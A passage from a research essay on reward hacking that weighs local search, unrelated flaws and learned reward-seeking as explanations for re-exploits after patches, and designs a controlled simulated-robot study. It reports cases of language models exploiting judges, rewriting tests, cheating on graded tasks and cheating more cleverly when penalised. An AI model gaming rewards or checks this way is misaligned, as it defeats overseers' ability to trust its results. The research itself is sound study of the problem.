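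The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this does not show that the o3 result was wrong.

The difference may be due to how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

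If a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works in only one task has at most 100 chances to earn reward, while a strategy that works in every task has up to 10,000.

Some evidence suggests that a model that learns to exploit one flaw becomes more likely to exploit others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning, models from the GPT-OSS family used held-out exploits much more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version unless its prompt mentioned grading and a grader was visible. Two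 tasks could therefore be close for this model only because both have a grader.

Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A general tendency to cheat would explain this, but so would a local search that found a variant the penalty missed.

A small walking policy is very unlikely to seek reward in this sense. It typically receives joint angles, speeds and a commanded direction, and returns motor commands. It has no description of its reward, so it has little opportunity to represent a grader. It has usually been trained on only one task, so a strategy that works across tasks would bring little advantage. Redwood Research's model of how training selects behaviour also takes into account how probable each pattern was initially, and for reward-seeking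 in a small robot network that probability must be close to zero.

The answer could differ for a robot controlled by a large pretrained model, or for a policy that receives its recent rewards as an input and has trained on many reward functions. Such a policy might learn to vary its behaviour until the reward rises. For ordinary robot reward design, though, the main explanations to compare are local search and unrelated flaws.

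| Change | Local search | Unrelated flaws | Learned reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the same exploit in a different way | The next exploit may change with the boundary of the patch | The same exploit comes next, unless the patch affects its return | Another exploit is likely, but its form is hard to predict |
| Start from scratch instead of from the old policy | The next exploit is less like the old one | The order of exploits stays much the same | The tendency disappears unless training teaches it again |
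| Move the policy to a task with a different flaw | Little advantage in finding the flaw | Little advantage in finding the flaw | The policy finds the flaw sooner |
| Change only what the policy believes about its grader | No effect | No effect | Behaviour changes |

### How retelling inflates similarity

A penalty for breaking white vases, followed by a broken blue vase, makes a better story than a penalty for breaking vases, followed by a wheel that spins in mid-air. Suppose that half of all re-exploits are close to the exploit before them, and that people retell close ones with probability 0.9 and distant ones with probability 0.3. Of 100 re-exploits, people will retell 45 close ones and 15 distant ones, so 75% of the stories will be about close ones.

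If c is the true share of re-exploits that are close, and people retell close and distant ones with probabilities a and b, then close re-exploits make up ca / (ca + (1 − c)b) of the stories. For example, if people were three times as likely to retell a close re-exploit as a distant one, close re-exploits would make up half of the stories even if they were only a quarter of all re-exploits.

A reader who knew the ratio a/b could correct for this, but the corrected share depends heavily on that ratio. If 75% of stories show a close re-exploit, the true share is 75% when people retell both kinds equally often, 50% when they retell close ones three times as often, and 25% when they retell them nine times as often. Nobody has measured this ratio for reward debugging. The bias also need not always favour close re-exploits, since the later retelling of Charles Ofria's story about digital organisms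 left out a fairly close one.

A story's wording can add to the effect. Sliding and hopping sound closer when the writer says "It found another way to cheat the speed reward" than when the writer describes the two movements.

### What the recorded cases support

Ofria's organisms are the best evidence that optimizers move to a similar strategy after a patch. Playing dead and varying at random are different behaviours, but both depended on the same flaw, the use of a separate test. Peter Krcah's motionless tower and somersaulting pole both benefited from being tall, but it is less clear that one correction would have stopped both.

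Other cases count against the idea that the new strategy resembles the old one, or are inconclusive. The two StarCraft exploits depended on very different flaws, but it is uncertain which came first. Cursor's model may have switched from broken tool calls to unnecessary questions, both of which let it avoid a bad score, but the order is unknown here too. Dynalize's counselling model may have gone to the opposite extreme, from replies that said too much to curt ones. Wu and Tang's models went from one way of rewriting tests to another, but without a patch in between.

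The language-model logs are also biased. Dynalize's duplicate check hides close variants, and SocioHack's model could read its patches, as a person can read a new law. Arbital supports the hypothesis by observing that when a law blocks a profitable practice, people often adopt a neighbouring one that barely complies. That is weaker evidence about a walking robot, which cannot read its penalties.

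Ward and colleagues' puzzle experiment comes closer to a fair test. All the main exploits earned full reward, so differences in reward cannot explain why the model chose one of the two remaining exploits over the other after the patch. How often the model had used each one before the patch might explain the choice.

The cases modestly support the idea that consecutive exploits often share a flaw. They give almost no support to the stronger claim that an optimizer moves to the nearest exploit. Testing that claim requires a list of the other exploits available at the time and a measure of distance chosen in advance, and none of the accounts has both.

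### Can a system learn what its patches are for?

Armstrong suggests treating patches as examples from which a system should learn a general rule, which would make the distance between exploits less important. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and the programmers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. From these patches, the robot should learn not to break vases. More ambitiously, he hopes that a system given patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" might work out that it should not imprison small children.

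The best objection is that a few examples fit many rules. One commenter argues that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, which should help because "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another replies that this fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. Robot gaits may well be an example, since "keep your knees off the ground" is much simpler than any definition of natural walking. Armstrong also worries that a system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. Apparently it was also Armstrong who wrote in a later comment that he no longer really agrees with the post, but he does not specify which parts.

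A more modest version, He and Dragan's method, avoids some of these problems. It treats all the rules that fit as possible and shows the designer cases that could expose mistakes. The designer has to notice what is wrong in those cases, and the method is not meant to generalize from vases to children.

Another commenter doubts that the problem is realistic, because developers already write fairly general fixes. Similarly, a grandfather who shouts at a child for breaking a white vase does not need to mention the blue ones, and he might also teach the child a safer way to sweep. The commenter argues that people who patch current AI systems know them well enough to judge when a broader fix is necessary. Peter Whidden's game-wide change to the novelty threshold in Pokémon Red supports this view.

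But a general fix is more likely to affect the intended behaviour, as the joint-speed penalty did when it made standing still earn more reward than walking. Designers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by changing what they measure, as Whidden did. For a walking robot, though, they would need a measure that separates good walking from everything else, and they usually resort to penalties because they do not have one.

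## What controlled study would settle the question?

Researchers could settle much of the question with a simulated walking robot whose reward contains flaws they planted. They would then know which exploits were available when they applied a patch and how much reward each one earned.

In the closest existing experiment, reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates to get that kind's "exposure". The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it began with the kind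 of answer that had the highest exposure.

They then repeated four runs with one kind of answer always marked wrong, which amounts to a patch. They correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four. Two of the patches blocked the kind of answer that had originally won, and the model took up a different one, 10 training steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. The judge would have accepted both replacements before the patch, so they were probably masked exploits.

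This is good evidence that a search can quickly switch to another exploit when others are available. But each patch was tested in only one run, every run restarted from the same starting model, and nobody measured whether the replacement answers resembled the blocked ones. A robot study could add warm starts, a placebo patch and a test of that resemblance.

### Planting and measuring the flaws

Suppose the robot has to walk down a corridor in episodes of fixed length and earns reward for forward speed. The researchers make its knees and shins slippery, so it can slide on either. They also make the speed sensor read too high when the robot rubs against the wall. The robot's options might then have these invented returns.

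| Behaviour | Original reward | Penalty for knee contact | Rough knees instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-sliding | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Wall-rubbing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shin-sliding | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Walking | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Before any training, the researchers choose a measure of distance between strategies, by which shin-sliding is closer to knee-sliding than wall-rubbing is. In half of the runs, they adjust the shins and the sensor so that shin-sliding returns 10 and wall-rubbing returns 9. Without this swap, a robot that always chose the higher return would appear to avoid strategies similar to knee-sliding.

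The researchers should first measure whether a planted exploit increases reward, because it may not. In a pilot for *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026), a language model that writes database queries had access to a table of ready-made answers. It read the table in 10.4% of attempts early in training and 1.7% later. Attempts that used the table received an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the others, so ordinary training mostly removed the exploit.

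The robot also has to be able to find each exploit. To measure how easy that is, the researchers can leave one flaw open at a time, train ten fresh policies and count how many find it. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 worthless answers among 174,760 from their original model, and had to teach it the patterns before any exploit took hold. A robot laboratory might likewise need to start every policy with a few demonstrations of each gait.

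The simulator will probably contain some flaws that nobody planted. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such flaws in 49 programming tasks. Language models wrote solutions meant to pass each task's tests without solving the problem, and Rajan ran them to check that they behaved differently from the correct solution. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and a stronger one on 57.8%. A robot laboratory should therefore search with the strongest optimizer it plans to use, since a weak one could miss more than half the flaws.

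Each patch also needs a practical test. In Rajan's study, a language model judged that new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. For the robot, a practical test means training a few policies with each patch and checking that knee-sliding stops and a good walk still earns 8.

The laboratory also needs a version of the corridor with every planted flaw fixed. If the robot walks badly there too, the planted flaws are not the cause. Jose and Stastny (2026) used this kind of control in *Shallow Beliefs* to study whether a language model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to behave badly elsewhere. They trained comparison models on the same tasks with all the vulnerabilities patched, which separated the effects of learning to cheat from those of training in general.

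### Sixteen conditions

The experiment compares four treatments of the knee-sliding flaw:

- **No change.** The robot can go on sliding, which shows what it would have done without a patch.
- **Placebo.** The robot loses as much reward as it would under the knee penalty, but its behaviour has no effect on the loss.
- **Penalty.** The reward drops when a knee touches the ground.
- **Repair.** The researchers make the knees rough and leave the reward alone.

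The study includes a placebo because any sudden loss of reward might disrupt a policy and send it towards a new behaviour. Each placebo run has a partner run with the real penalty, and at each stage of training it loses as much reward as its partner does on average. All episodes are the same length, so the robot can't avoid the deduction by falling over, and the ranking of behaviours stays the same. A penalty for an unrelated movement, such as turning the head, would be a worse placebo because the robot might change its gait to avoid it.

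The researchers test each of the four treatments with both warm and fresh starts and with both a weaker and a stronger optimizer, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. The two optimizers could be the same algorithm with fewer or more simulated robots practising at once, provided the stronger one trains robots to walk better in the fully repaired corridor.

The work would then go as follows:

1. With each optimizer, train separate policies under the original reward until 40 of them slide on their knees. Report how many never did.
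2. Make four copies of each policy, give each copy a different treatment, and continue training for a fixed number of steps.
3. For each treatment and optimizer, train 40 more policies from scratch, for as long as both of the earlier stages together.
4. Save every policy at regular intervals, and re-score its behaviour under every version of the reward. Run it with both smooth and rough knees.
5. Label what each policy does, both when a new exploit first appears and at the end of training.

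The 40 policies in the first step must come from separate training runs. Forty copies of a single policy that slides on its knees would share the same quirks, so the result might depend on that one policy's history.

### Labels, predictions and stopping

Software can label each use of a planted exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid exploits in text games and wrote a function for each one that returns 1 when a player uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. A similar function for knee-sliding could check whether the robot's knees carry its weight for more than half the distance.

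People still have to label anything unexpected. They should watch clips that hide the reward and the texture of the knees, so that they can't guess the treatment. Asking them concrete questions, such as which parts of the body touch the ground, would also help. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task but only 0.54 for whether its movement looked natural.

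The researchers should publish disagreements along with the final labels. Rajan had a second language model review 169 suspect solutions without showing it the first model's verdicts. The second model confirmed 56 of the 60 solutions that the first had marked wrong, but it also rejected 32 others.

Training must continue after a new exploit appears, because another may replace it. In three of four runs in which Lyu and colleagues had taught the model two particular patterns, the second pattern replaced the first 10 to 130 steps after the first had taken hold. The researchers should fix the length of training, the definition of an exploit and the main comparisons before the first run.

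*RHyVE* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models for simulated control tasks, is a useful precedent. For its main comparisons, the researchers fixed the methods, random seeds, rewards and measures before combining any results. They also listed every saved policy and the rule for switching rewards.

Predictions should be public even when they fail. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) predicted before 16 training runs whether a countermeasure would suppress cheating, was right about 13, and reported the misses. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, registered a hand check of 24 programs but had to abandon it because 8 of the verdicts depended on faults in the tests. The replacement check also failed. Zhang published both failures and sensibly decided to calculate, before any future check of this kind, whether a sound method would have at least an 80% chance of passing.

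### What the results would mean

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Masking | The new exploit beat walking under the original reward, and it follows both the penalty and the repair |
| Creation by the patch | Walking beat the new exploit under the original reward, and the exploit follows the penalty but not the repair or the placebo |
| Local search | After the penalty, warm starts lead to shin-sliding more often than fresh starts do, even when wall-rubbing pays more |
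| Unrelated flaws | Warm and fresh starts both lead to the exploit that pays more, after allowing for ease of discovery |
| Disruption by any loss of reward | The new exploit is as common with the placebo as with the penalty |
| Change without a patch | The new exploit is as common when nothing changes |

Masking and local search can both be true, since a local search may pick the closer of two masked exploits. Swapping the returns lets the study distinguish local search from simple reward-following fairly well. In a condition where each of the 40 robots adopts one of the two planted alternatives, 20 will slide on their shins if they simply follow the reward, and all 40 will if they always choose the closer exploit. Runs from fresh starts show how far ease of discovery alone moves the number of shin-sliders away from 20.

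Many robots may learn to walk, which would be evidence that a narrow patch can work even when two other exploits earn more reward than walking. Comparing the two optimizers would show whether the patch still works when the optimizer is stronger. A stronger optimizer might find a new exploit more often because it finds more of the available ones. It might also end up with the closer exploit less often, because it can reach a distant one with a higher return.

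The knee penalty is unlikely to produce a patch-created exploit, so the researchers should also run a small extra group with a joint-speed penalty large enough to make standing still the best option. If the analysis doesn't identify standing still as a patch-created exploit, the method is faulty.

### How many runs?

Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Suppose that another exploit follows 50% of repairs and 80% of penalties. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs for each group:

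n = (1.96√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.842√(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 38.5

The value 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Each group needs about 39 runs, or 45 with a common correction for small samples. Forty is a convenient compromise because it divides evenly between the two sets of returns.

Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5 from 0.6 takes 388 runs per group. Testing whether a patch's effect depends on the optimizer takes about four times as many runs in total as testing an average effect of the same size.

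Jose and Stastny could use only four or five training runs per condition because they measured a graded score and the gap was large. In their main comparison, one group's scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 and the other's from 0.37 to 0.55. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so complete separation gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible for groups of this size. With a yes-or-no outcome and five runs per group, an exact test would detect a difference between rates of 0.5 and 0.8 only about 7% of the time.

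The training run has to be the unit of analysis, because filming each robot a thousand times would only measure the same 40 policies more precisely.

The full design needs 640 runs for the 16 conditions and at least 80 for the original knee-sliders. At an average of one hour per run on one graphics processor, these 720 runs would take 720 hours, about three times the 242 hours that Lyu and colleagues used. At five hours per run, they would take 3,600 hours. A smaller version could use a single optimizer, with all four treatments from a warm start and only the penalty from a fresh one. It would need 240 runs and would still test for local search.

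### Would planted flaws behave like natural ones?

Some evidence suggests that planted flaws exaggerate the problem. Zhang studied a natural flaw, a set of programming tests that accepts certain wrong programs. Five training runs used these tests and five used a much larger set, with everything else the same. Under the original tests, wrong programs received a steady share of the reward and did not spread over 400 steps. Among programs that the tests accepted, untrained models gave the same wrong output at least as often as trained models on 9 of 11 persistent errors.

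The worthless answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, often became dominant. One likely reason is that a wrong program in Zhang's experiment earned no more reward than a correct one, whereas a worthless answer to the hard mathematics problems often earned reward when an honest attempt would have failed. Researchers who plant flaws choose ones that increase reward, while many natural flaws may increase it too little to matter.

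A laboratory could reduce this problem by reintroducing flaws from real projects. Thomas and colleagues turned some of the faults in their catalogue into changes that software can insert automatically. For a walking robot, researchers could remove the torso-height rule that blocked hip-sliding, or restore an old error in the simulated physics. Planted flaws would be a more convincing substitute if they gave results similar to those from reintroduced flaws.

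Even then, the experiment would measure what an optimizer does when particular exploits are available. It couldn't estimate the re-exploit rate in ordinary projects, which also depends on how many flaws their rewards contain and how well their designers write patches. Estimating that rate would require several teams to record every patch they make over a fixed period, whether or not it worked.

### What existing records could still show

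Laboratories may already have some of this evidence saved. If a team kept a policy from just before a patch, both versions of the reward, and a working simulator, it can continue training with and without the patch years later. A dated list of reward changes would settle disputes about the order of events, like the one over StarCraft. If teams released their failed runs, or even just the number of patches each project needed, researchers could start to correct for selective reporting.

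Each run in the study has to load the right files. Some of Rajan's repair runs loaded 20 exploits from a results file that a later run had overwritten. Nineteen of those exploits differed from the verified versions, but no error message appeared. Giving every reward and policy a permanent identifier would prevent this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends keeping versions of the whole reward specification, including thresholds and the rules for scaling scores.

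*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format for such records. Developers would keep a document for each system and update it as the system changes. The document's six sections cover basic details, goals, affected institutions, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Developers would list known cases of reward hacking in the same field and explain how their system avoids them. They would also name events that should trigger a review, and keep a changelog with the date and reason for each update.

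The changelog would fill one of the largest gaps in the published stories. But Gilbert and colleagues were mainly concerned with how deployed systems affect society, and their template doesn't require an exploit's return before and after a patch, or a comparison run. Even if a team completed every section, a reader might still be unable to tell a masked exploit from one the patch created.

The format has attracted interest, but there is little sign that developers, whether companies or robot laboratories, have adopted it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the worked examples themselves, on a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, with help from the chatbot's designers at Meta. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the proposal as prominent, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, includes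 it in an online course. The project's website, Reward Reports, offers a template and advertises for interns.

In *Deep RL Course documentation*, Lambert invites the public to write reports on important systems, arguing that private companies face little regulation and so the work falls to outsiders. Outsiders can document a finished system fairly well, but they can't know about a penalty that a team tried one day and removed the next.

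### A minimal report for one patch

A much shorter form would be enough for studying re-exploits. This example uses an invented patch to a walking robot.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and reward versions | 3 March, version 14 to version 15 |
| Exploit and how the team noticed it | Knee-sliding, seen on video; the return had looked normal |
| Exact change | Penalty for knee contact; nothing else changed |
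| Starting policy | Warm start from the last policy of run 31 |
| Returns before and after the change | Knee-sliding 12 and 6; walking 8 and 8; hopping 10 and 10 |
| Length of training, set in advance | 2,000 updates |
| Results of all patched runs | Hopping in three, walking in two |
| Results without the patch | Knee-sliding in all five |
| Saved files | Both rewards, the simulator version, and the first and last policy of each run |

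The return for hopping under version 14 is easy to leave out, because nobody had seen the robot hop when that version was in use. The team can add it later by re-scoring. Only the runs without the patch need much extra computing, and a team that doesn't have enough computing for them should write "none" in that row so that readers know there was no comparison.
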